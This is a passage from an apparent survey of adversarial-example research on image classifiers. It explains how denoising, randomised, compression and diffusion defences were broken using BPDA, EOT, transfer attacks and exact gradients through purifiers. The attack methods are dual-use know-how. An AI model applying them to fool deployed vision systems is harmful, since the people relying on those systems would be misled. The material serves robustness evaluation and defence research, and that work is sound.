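| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| HGD, logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HGD, label-guided | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

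Logit-guided HGD lost only half a percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images and did better than ensemble adversarial training under every attack in the table. It also needed far less training data than ensemble adversarial training, which used all 1.2 million ImageNet training images.

HGD also helped with a classifier and with classes that it had not been trained on. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet from 48.6% to 72.7% under transfer attacks at 16/255, nearly as much as one trained for that ResNet. When Liao and colleagues left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of the training data, HGD still raised accuracy on those classes from 15.3% to 65.7% under the "white-box" attacks at 16/255.

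But the "white-box" attacks used the gradients of the classifier without the denoiser, and Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that such attacks should be called oblivious. One sign of the problem is that accuracy in the label-guided row rose from 74.9% on unaltered images to 75.8% under attack at 4/255. A worst-case search can never raise accuracy, because every budget allows the attacker to leave the image unchanged, so these attacks did not measure worst-case accuracy.

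The transfer test was more realistic but fairly weak. The undefended classifier still got 41.0% of the images right at the largest budget, and neither attack used momentum. HGD had also trained on examples from FGSM and four-step I-FGSM, so only the surrogate was new. The results are good evidence that HGD can undo the kinds of perturbation it was trained on, but much weaker evidence that it can undo other kinds.

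### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition organised by Google Brain at the NIPS 2017 conference set HGD against attacks written by other people. Entrants submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences. The organisers ran the final round as follows:

1. They collected 5,000 new images with ImageNet labels and kept them secret from the entrants.
2. They split the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.
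3. They ran every attack on every batch, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch, and cut back any change that exceeded the budget.
4. They ran every defence on every altered image and gave it one point for each correct label.

The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Attacks that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count towards the defences' scores. The published point totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted.

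Liao and colleagues' entry was more elaborate than the system in their own tests. It used four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. Two of the classifiers had been through ensemble adversarial training, so the result does not isolate the effect of denoising. The team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on several networks at once.

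After the competition, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. The table compares this with the average accuracy over all attacks, which they had used to rank the defences.

| Place | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HGD with four classifiers | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, with an adversarially trained network | 92.4% | 25.2% |
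| 4 | Median filter, with several adversarially trained networks | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 24 | Entry by Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline, one adversarially trained network | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Failures of this kind barely lower the average because each of the 145 attacks accounts for only about 0.7 percentage points of it. A defence could get every image wrong under one attack and still average 99.3%. HGD made about 34,000 errors in 725,000 classifications, and one attack caused about 4,400 of them, or 13%.

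The average also depends on which attacks were entered. Weak attacks raise it, and Kurakin and colleagues, in their report on the competition, describe the targeted attacks as much weaker than the untargeted ones. The average suits a defender who expects to face a randomly chosen entrant, but one who expects attackers to copy whatever works should prefer the 24th-placed entry, which was 8 points behind HGD on average and 42 points ahead in the worst case.

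Even the worst score is a generous estimate of robust accuracy, because it comes from applying the same attack to every image. Counting only the images that a defence got right under all 145 attacks might give a much lower figure.

Kurakin and colleagues argue that a competition simulates real security better than a test by a defence's own designers, because independent teams are trying to win. The competition had this advantage over the tests in the HGD paper, but the attackers had no access to the defences and could not query them, so nobody could design an attack specifically against HGD.

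### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

A white-box attack on HGD treats the denoiser and classifier as one model and computes the gradient of the loss back through the classifier, then the denoiser, to the altered image. The denoiser is a U-Net, which is differentiable, and HGD uses no randomness, so ordinary machine-learning software computes this gradient automatically.

A one-pixel example shows how much the denoiser's gradient can matter. Suppose the bare classifier's loss rises with the pixel value, and the denoiser over-corrects by subtracting 1.5 times any change. An oblivious attacker, who ignores the denoiser, raises the pixel by ε. The classifier receives a change of ε − 1.5ε = −0.5ε, so the loss falls and the attack appears to have failed. The gradient through the whole system has the opposite sign. An attacker who follows it lowers the pixel by ε, the classifier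 receives +0.5ε, and the loss rises. The denoiser halves the effect of the best attack but doesn't prevent it. A real denoiser's response varies with the pattern of noise across the image, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

Uesato and colleagues were the first to report such an attack on HGD. The defended model was 75% accurate in their own version of the oblivious test, at a budget of only 2/255. Running PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%. They point to a similar result from an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, in which a denoising network helped against an oblivious attacker but made the combined system easier to fool for an attacker who used its gradients.

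Athalye and Carlini (2018) then tested the code and trained model that Liao and colleagues had released. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, they report that ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a budget of 4/255, reduced accuracy to 0%. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% at the same budget. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time. Athalye and Carlini also broke Pixel Deflection, another CVPR 2018 defence.

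These results establish whether the tested models resist white-box attacks, but not how hard HGD is to fool without access to its parameters.

### The case for black-box tests

Liao and colleagues had already argued that defences against black-box attacks are more desirable, because white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems. An operator can keep a model's parameters on its own servers, and an attacker without them cannot run the attack that reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%.

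Others gave this argument some support. Kurakin and colleagues thought the competition results suggested that practical systems might become reasonably robust to black-box attacks. Uesato and colleagues thought much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory, but they named HGD as an example of progress against black-box attacks. Transfer attacks also deserve particular attention from defenders because they are hard to notice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that the attacker sends the target no trial queries that might reveal the attack.

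Athalye and Carlini replied that a black-box attacker may still know that a denoiser is present, so an oblivious test is too weak even for this setting. They added that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. This second point was a prediction, and HGD's record against transfer attacks was still good on average when they made it.

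### Stronger transfer attacks

The prediction came true for HGD within about a year. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), three of whom had helped design HGD, tested eight defences in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They generated adversarial examples against four undefended networks at once, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

FGSM fooled HGD on 4.9% of the images, the lowest rate for any of the eight defences. MI-FGSM raised this to 38.6%, and blurring its gradient at each step raised it to 73.3%. The strongest attack, which combined blurring with random resizing and padding, fooled HGD on 82.6% of the images, close to its 82% average across all eight defences. HGD therefore no longer did better than the average defence, although none of the attackers' surrogate models had a denoiser.

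Dong, Pang and colleagues suggest that defended and ordinary models rely on different parts of an image, so an example tied too closely to one ordinary model fails to transfer to a defended one. The denoiser's training may also have contributed, because HGD learned from FGSM and I-FGSM examples, while blurring the gradient produces much smoother perturbations. This would fit the results of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who tested 23 attacks on 11 defences, including HGD, and found that a defence can overfit to attacks that resemble the examples used to build it.

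The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues repeated the test with many more attacks, most of which used only an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates at 16/255 against HGD, an adversarially trained model and the benchmark's seven ordinary targets. MEF was the best attack that changes only the gradient calculation, and OPS was the best that transforms the image.

| Attack | HGD | Adversarially trained model | Mean of seven ordinary models |
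|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9% | 40.6% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 47.5% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 98.1% | 60.9% | 96.5% |

HGD looks much safer than an ordinary model under I-FGSM but does no better than one under MEF and OPS. The benchmark does not compare the same classifier with and without HGD, so the difference between the columns only roughly measures what the denoiser contributes. Even so, the results show fairly clearly that HGD protects against weak transfer attacks but gives little or no protection against strong ones.

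HGD also ranks far above adversarial training under I-FGSM but far below it under OPS. Errors that the adversarially trained model makes without any attack probably account for much of its 39.7%. One weak attack in the benchmark scored only 1.4% against HGD, so HGD makes few such errors.

Targeted attacks can also succeed against HGD. The input-transformation attack L2T, run for 300 steps on ResNet-50, made HGD give the attacker's chosen label on 86.8% of the images.

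These results undermine the argument that HGD is adequate when attackers lack its parameters. The attacker in the benchmark needs only a public ResNet-50 and does not have to know that a denoiser exists. The main limitation is that the benchmark allows changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit under which Athalye and Carlini broke HGD. Transfer attacks usually need larger changes than white-box attacks, so HGD may still offer some protection against attackers limited to smaller changes. Retraining the denoiser on examples from newer attacks might also help against those attacks, since Liao and colleagues noted that its performance depends on the attacks in its training set.

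An attacker who knows that a denoiser is present but lacks its parameters could do more than this by building a denoiser into the surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes such a test, which runs the attack through one purifier and tries the resulting examples on others.

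## How do you attack a defence that hides or randomises its gradient?

The white-box attacks on HGD worked because ordinary software could compute a gradient through the denoiser. Other defences round the pixel values, replace pixels at random or run a long chain of calculations, which gives PGD a gradient that is zero, noisy or wrong. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attacker has no useful gradient for finding them. Defensive distillation, which enlarged the logits until the gradient vanished, was an early example.

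### Three forms of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They describe three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, either because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
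- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs many calculations in sequence. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the stages, so 50 stages that each halve it shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

To find out how common this was, they examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without mathematical proof, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the budget and assumptions each paper had set. The table gives the results for these seven without any added adversarial training.

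| Defence | What it does | Form of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress, crop or rebuild the image | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
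| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative network | Vanishing | 55% |

The two papers that did not rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower either paper's reported accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The other method kept only 15% at about half that budget.

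### BPDA: the real filter forwards, a stand-in backwards

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the remedy for shattered gradients. Let R be a filter with no useful derivative and s a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the real filter on the current image: v = R(xₜ).
2. Give v to the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to v in the usual way.
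4. Carry that gradient back to xₜ using the derivative of s instead of the derivative of R. If s is the identity, s(x) = x, its derivative is 1 and the gradient passes through unchanged.
5. Take a PGD step on xₜ and clip as usual.

The attacker tests the finished image on the real defence.

Suppose the filter rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the derivative there is zero. It is zero everywhere except at 0.05, 0.15 and the other jump points, where it does not exist. PGD multiplies the classifier's gradient by this zero and never moves the pixel.

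With BPDA, the attacker ignores the filter's zero gradient. If the classifier's loss rises with the filtered value, steps of 2/255 take the pixel from 0.43 to 0.438, 0.446 and 0.454. The filter's output stays at 0.4 for two steps and jumps to 0.5 on the third. The classifier's input has then changed by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

A pixel that starts at 0.40 cannot reach the next jump within the budget, so changing it does not affect the filter's output. But if the pixel values are spread evenly between the jumps, about 31% of them can cross one in the desired direction. Each crossing changes the output by 0.1, so the average change over many pixels is about 0.031, which equals the budget and matches what the identity would give. The identity's derivative is therefore roughly right for the image as a whole, although it is wrong for each pixel.

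BPDA uses the stand-in only in the backward pass, because an attack that also uses it in the forward pass searches for errors in a different model from the defended one. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Even when applied correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than usual because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

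### When the identity is a poor stand-in

The identity makes sense only if the filter's output resembles its input pixel by pixel. Thermometer encoding does not even keep the format: with ten levels, it turns 0.66 into 1111110000. Digit k of that string jumps from 0 to 1 when the pixel value x passes k/10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp,

sₖ(x) = min( max(x − k/10, 0), 1 ),

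which has a slope of 1 above k/10. At about 8/255, the designers' own attack had left an accuracy of 50%, and BPDA with the ramp left 0%. Adding adversarial training had raised the designers' figure to 80%. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained against their weak attack, so the model had never learned to resist a strong one.

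Filters that crop or rotate an image keep its format but move its contents, so using the identity as their derivative assigns the gradient to the wrong pixels. To measure the effect, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, using only transformations with exact derivatives. It then compared stand-ins with the true gradient on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. The defence's accuracy under attack was 26.06% with exact gradients, 41.25% with the identity, and 65.28% with small neural networks trained to imitate most of the transformations, which was the method used in BaRT's original evaluation.

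A trained stand-in can therefore be worse than none. In these networks, each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while a crop can move content much farther across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also been trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images that earlier transformations had already changed. The full version of BaRT includes some transformations without derivatives. Against it, an attack that used exact gradients wherever they existed and trained networks elsewhere reduced accuracy to 25.24%, compared with 52.32% for an attack that used trained networks for nearly every transformation.

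It is therefore better to keep exact derivatives where they exist and to rewrite other operations in differentiable form where possible. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying this, and mention BPDA for operations that can't be rewritten.

When a defence repeats one operation many times, the best way to compute gradients may be through a shorter version of the defence. *Keep It Real* tested 50 rounds of JPEG compression against attacks with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 67.92% when the attack computed gradients through a differentiable version of all 50 rounds, but 7.10% when it used only one round. A defence with a single round had 5.50% accuracy, so the other 49 rounds had mostly masked the gradient.

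Athalye and colleagues also propose searching only among images that the filter R leaves unchanged, so that the attacker doesn't need its derivative. If a differentiable function h produces such images from a code z, so that R(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can optimise z and drop R from the calculation. Against Defense-GAN, they found adversarial digits among the outputs of its generative network. A perfect version of the defence would have returned these digits unaltered, but the real one searches for the nearest output imperfectly and changed them enough that the attack failed. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of the images.

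### EOT: averaging over random draws

When a defence makes random choices, the attacker needs an image that fools it for most of them. Write r for one draw of the random choices and J(x, r) for the resulting loss. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss, and it estimates the gradient from n independent draws:

∇ₓ E[J(x, r)] = E[∇ₓJ(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x, rᵢ).

The method came from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, in which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) set out to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any angle. They treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as the random draw and 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In their simulations, they took an average across 40 views at each step. Because rendering was slow, they reused most of the views from the previous step and required at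 least eight new ones.

One random draw is not enough to estimate the gradient of a randomised defence. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 for 40% of the defence's random choices and −1 for the other 60%. The average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel's value, but the gradient from a single draw is negative 60% of the time.

| Draws averaged per step | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that it points the wrong way |
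|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 17% |
| 40 | 0.31 | 2% |

Taking more steps does not fix this. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw per step it moves the pixel down in 60% of the steps and drifts in the wrong direction. The attack has to average the gradients before taking the sign, so that the few large positive gradients can outweigh the many small negative ones. The noise in the average is proportional to 1/√n for n draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

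Averaging separately generated adversarial examples doesn't work well either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined Mixup Inference, which blends each input with randomly chosen images. Its designers had run PGD several times and averaged the resulting examples, which left accuracy at about 57% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends within each PGD step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same classifier without the defence scored 42.5%.

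### What averaging costs

The number of gradient computations per image is

steps × draws × restarts.

Plain PGD with 200 steps needs 200 gradient computations. With 40 random draws per step and ten restarts, it needs 80,000. Restarts cannot replace draws, even when an evaluator has limited computing time.

The defence ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity and many restarts, but did not average over the deletions. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack with 200 steps and found an accuracy of 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Averaging over 40 draws per step reduced it to 15%. BPDA with the identity relies on the reconstruction resembling the original image, and they found that it often did not. Restricting BPDA to the reconstruction and using exact gradients for the deletions seemed likely to help, but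 made the attack slightly weaker. The advice to keep exact derivatives is therefore a good starting point, but it still needs testing on each defence.

The number of draws needed also depends on the defence. Ten per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning to 0%. For a tuned defence similar to BaRT, Sitawarin and colleagues found that standard EOT left 70.79% accuracy on the ten-class ImageNet subset. Their own attack, which used a different loss and optimiser and drew partly on ideas from transfer attacks, left 6.34%. They attribute the difference to the variance of the gradients. A paper's use of EOT is therefore weak evidence that its attack coped well with the randomness.

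Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the defence's random choices and attacking the resulting deterministic system. If that attack fails, randomness is not the obstacle and something else in the attack needs repair. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually.

### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into small blocks, expresses each as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strengths of those patterns. The rounding shatters the gradient, but a compressed photograph still looks much like the original, so the identity function is a reasonable substitute for JPEG when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this substitution to break the JPEG defence in their study of the ICLR defences.

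*Keep It Real* lets us compare several ways to obtain the gradient. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind JPEG compression under attacks with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy without an attack was about 70%.

| Source of the gradient | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, ignoring JPEG | 10 | 65.68% |
| BPDA with the identity | 10 | 18.70% |
| Differentiable version of JPEG | 10 | 8.72% |
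| BPDA with a trained U-Net | 100 | 5.19% |
| Differentiable version of JPEG | 400 | 0.26% |

The U-Net attack had ten times as many steps as the identity attack, so the table does not show that the U-Net is the better stand-in. Its results do mean that an oblivious test would have made JPEG look like an excellent defence. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports 0% for JPEG in every test that combined BPDA with EOT, although EOT has nothing to average because JPEG makes no random choices.

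### Random resizing and padding

This defence enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. Every step has a usable gradient, so the attacker needs EOT but not BPDA.

The defence draws from 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers attacked a small fixed set of them and reported 32.8% accuracy on images that the classifier had got right before the attack. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. But an attacker doesn't have to try them all, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of random draws usually fools it under new ones too. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations of about 8/255. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as a transfer attack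 can overfit to its surrogate.

### Pixel Deflection and the rule for counting successes

Attacking Pixel Deflection requires both techniques. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) introduced this defence in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. It picks pixels at random, mostly away from the main object, and replaces each with another pixel from a small square around it. It then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which separates coarse structure from fine detail and shrinks the weak detail.

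Prakash and colleagues made their filter non-differentiable because they knew attackers could differentiate through earlier ones. They tested it against six attacks, including FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but left out PGD, saying it did not scale well to large images. In their experiments, the defence overwrote only about 0.1% of the pixels, so the deflected image is almost identical to its input. This makes the overwriting step an easy target for BPDA.

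Athalye and Carlini ran PGD at a budget of 4/255, using BPDA for that step, and reduced accuracy to 0%. Their targeted attack succeeded on 97% of the images. Because the defence is randomised, they counted a success only if the defended classifier gave the target label at least nine times out of ten.

A rule like this matters because a random defence can misclassify an image by chance. An image that fools it on half of all runs has only about a 1% chance of passing the nine-out-of-ten test. If one error in ten runs were enough, an image that fools the defence on 10% of runs would pass 65% of the time. Athalye and colleagues required ten errors out of ten for random resizing.

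Strict rules for when an attack on a randomised defence counts as successful favour the defence, so a success under them is more convincing. They can also understate the danger, because an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs the classifier to err only once. Sitawarin and colleagues instead reported the average accuracy over ten independent runs. Under any rule, the final score should come from fresh random draws. If the evaluator keeps the image that did best on a few draws and scores it on those same draws, the attack will look stronger than it is.

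### Are realistic reconstructions robust or masked?

Interest in compression as a defence continued after JPEG failed. Newer compression models are neural networks, and some invent plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, to replace what compression removed. *Keep It Real* calls this property realism and argues that it makes a defence hard to attack for reasons other than gradient masking. The idea is that realistic output stays close to the photographs the classifier was trained on, while the invented detail covers the attacker's changes.

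Hyperprior, one of the models tested, has low realism and clearly masks its gradients. At 4/255, PGD with the true gradients left ResNet-50's accuracy at about 79%, the same as without an attack. Replacing those gradients with random noise made no real difference. Using the identity as a stand-in lowered accuracy to 10.94%, and using a trained U-Net lowered it to 0.98%. The trained stand-in worked very well here, unlike with BaRT.

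CRDR, a model with an adjustable realism setting, is much harder to judge. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 with CRDR in front of it, under a PGD attack that uses true gradients and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
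| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism helps at every step count. Part of its lead comes from higher accuracy on unaltered images, but the classifier also keeps a larger share of that accuracy under attack. After 400 steps, it keeps 31% of its original accuracy with high realism and 17% with low.

*Keep It Real* gives three reasons to think that this is robustness rather than gradient masking. First, 400 steps at 16/255 reduce the high-realism accuracy to 1.30%, so the gradients clearly carry information. Second, true gradients beat the stand-ins at 4/255, whereas the stand-ins did better against Hyperprior. Ten steps of PGD with true gradients left 35.88% accuracy on the full test set, compared with 47.62% when the U-Net was the stand-in and 56.36% when the identity was. Third, the loss surface is no more irregular with high realism than with low, so masking doesn't easily explain the difference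 between the two settings.

These points rule out a gradient as useless as Hyperprior's, but not partial masking. Success at 16/255 shows that the gradient leads to some adversarial example in a large space, but the same attack could still miss the rarer ones within 4/255. Both settings have a much rougher loss surface than the bare classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to 0.33 compared with 0.05. At 16/255 the U-Net did better than ten steps with true gradients, leaving 7.98% instead of 13.93%. Even at 4/255, attacking the high-realism version of CRDR with gradients from a less realistic setting worked slightly better than using its own. *Keep It Real* acknowledges that some masking remains.

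Researchers often check a defence for five common signs of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that passing this check cannot prove that masking is absent.

Realism probably does make the attack harder, but the 36% measured with ten steps seems to come largely from stopping early. The 19% after 400 steps is a better upper bound, and its slow decline after 200 steps suggests that running the same attack for longer would lower it little. A different attack might lower it more, since the CRDR tests relied mainly on cross-entropy. The tests also reported each attack's accuracy separately, and counting an image as broken when any of the attacks succeeds could lower the figure further.

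Even at face value, the protection is modest. When the researchers put CRDR in front of 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models, accuracy under PGD fell for all 11. At 4/255, accuracy was between 58% and 71% without CRDR and between 52% and 67% with it.

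## How robust are diffusion purifiers under proper attack?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used such a model to build a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to an incoming image, removes it and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Most later diffusion purifiers work in much the same way. Diffusion purifiers are harder to attack than JPEG compression or random resizing because they combine a long calculation with randomness at almost every step. Evaluators have disagreed widely about how robust they are. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, published robust accuracies range from 42% to 81%.

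### How DiffPure cleans an image

The forward process mixes the image x with Gaussian noise z:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z.

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the step t rises. A full diffusion model has 1,000 steps, but DiffPure stops at step 100 on CIFAR-10 so that the image remains recognisable. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a noise schedule in which a₁₀₀ is about 0.90, so at that step the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

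The reverse process runs from step 100 to step 0. At each step, a neural network estimates the noise in the image and the sampler removes part of it. The original sampler, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise each time. A later one, DDIM, adds none and can take much larger steps.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy adversarial images move closer together as t rises. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, describe the resulting trade-off, in which t must be large enough to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve what the picture shows. The theorem does not determine that value of t. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the original class.

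The noise at step 100 is too weak to hide an adversarial perturbation from a network that responds to the perturbation's direction. Diffusion models scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change to any one value. But the attacker changes 3,072 values in a coordinated way. The whole perturbation has an L2 length of about 3.3, while the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of 0.32. DiffPure therefore depends on the denoiser and classifier not responding to the perturbation's direction, and a white-box attacker looks for a direction they do respond to.

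### Three ways to compute the gradient

Ordinary backpropagation keeps every layer's output in memory until it has computed the gradient. DiffPure runs its network 100 times per image, so backpropagating through it takes about 100 times as much memory as backpropagating through a single pass. Many early evaluations avoided this by using BPDA with the identity. Researchers have since used three other methods.

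**The adjoint method** treats the reverse process as a differential equation. It finds the gradient by solving a second equation, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used it to test DiffPure. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

**A surrogate process** removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates directly through this shorter process, then tests the resulting adversarial image on the full defence. Lee and Kim proposed this method for purifiers that do not fit in memory. The surrogate's exact gradient only approximates the gradient of the full defence.

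**Checkpointing** gives the exact gradient of the full defence. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and discards everything else the network computed. In the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time from its stored image, using the same random noise as in the forward pass. This saves most of the memory but requires roughly one more forward pass. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined checkpointing with PGD and EOT.

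All three methods still need EOT to handle the randomness. With 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, attacking one image means computing 4,000 gradients. If each gradient passes through 100 denoising steps, that takes 400,000 forward and 400,000 backward passes through the network.

Because these attacks take so much compute, papers on purifiers usually test 512 images instead of all 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. For an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of 512 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The smaller margins these papers report often cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same images.

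### How DiffPure's reported accuracy fell

Lee and Kim attacked several purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but 46.84% when it used gradients from a surrogate process. The defence and the budget were the same, so the 27.5-point difference came from the quality of the gradient.

The accuracy of other defences fell further. GDMP, which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, had 75.59% accuracy under BPDA but 24.06% under the surrogate attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because keeping the result close to an adversarial input also restores the perturbation. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% when Lee and Kim differentiated through it directly.

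Poor gradients can even make a harmful defence look helpful. SODEF, another defence without diffusion, protects a classifier that has 53.69% accuracy on its own under the AutoAttack suite. With SODEF, accuracy rose to 57.76% when AutoAttack used adjoint gradients but fell to 49.28% when it used direct backpropagation, so SODEF had made the classifier easier to fool.

Li and colleagues later collected results for DiffPure under successive attacks and added their own:

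| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues' original test | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim's method | 51.13% |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.83% |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 40 draws | 45.64% |
| Exact gradients, 400 steps, 20 draws | 46.16% |

Lee and Kim's 51.13% and 46.84% are both correct. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, 46.84% is for the classifier WideResNet-28-10 and 51.13% is for the larger WideResNet-70-16. Comparing 45.83% with 46.84% would therefore make the exact gradient look almost useless. Li and colleagues compare their result with 51.13%, an improvement of about five points.

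Doubling the number of draws or steps made no real difference, so increasing them further probably wouldn't strengthen this attack. A different loss or starting point might still work better.

### Why the identity fails as a stand-in

BPDA with the identity worked well against JPEG but made DiffPure look far more robust than it was. In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offered the explanation that simple filters and JPEG return an image close to their input, whereas diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. Chen and Lu measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels for DiffPure's output on ImageNet. This corresponds to a typical change of about 13 brightness levels per pixel value, which is more than most attackers are allowed to make.

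How well the identity stands in for a purifier depends on how the output responds to changes in the input, not simply on how much the purifier alters the image. A purifier that made every image slightly darker by the same amount would alter every pixel, but its derivative would still be exactly 1. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also tested this response by randomly raising and lowering input values. At many locations, the purified value moved in the same direction whether the input value had gone up or down. Under the identity, these movements would be opposite, so it gives the attacker poor guidance there.

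The same study measured the effect on attacks. It used 500 ImageNet-type images, a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps, with five draws per step for the two attacks that used EOT. The attacker computed adversarial examples through a three-step DDIM purifier, then tried them on other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50. The study's own attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with EOT and the true gradient of the three-step purifier. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

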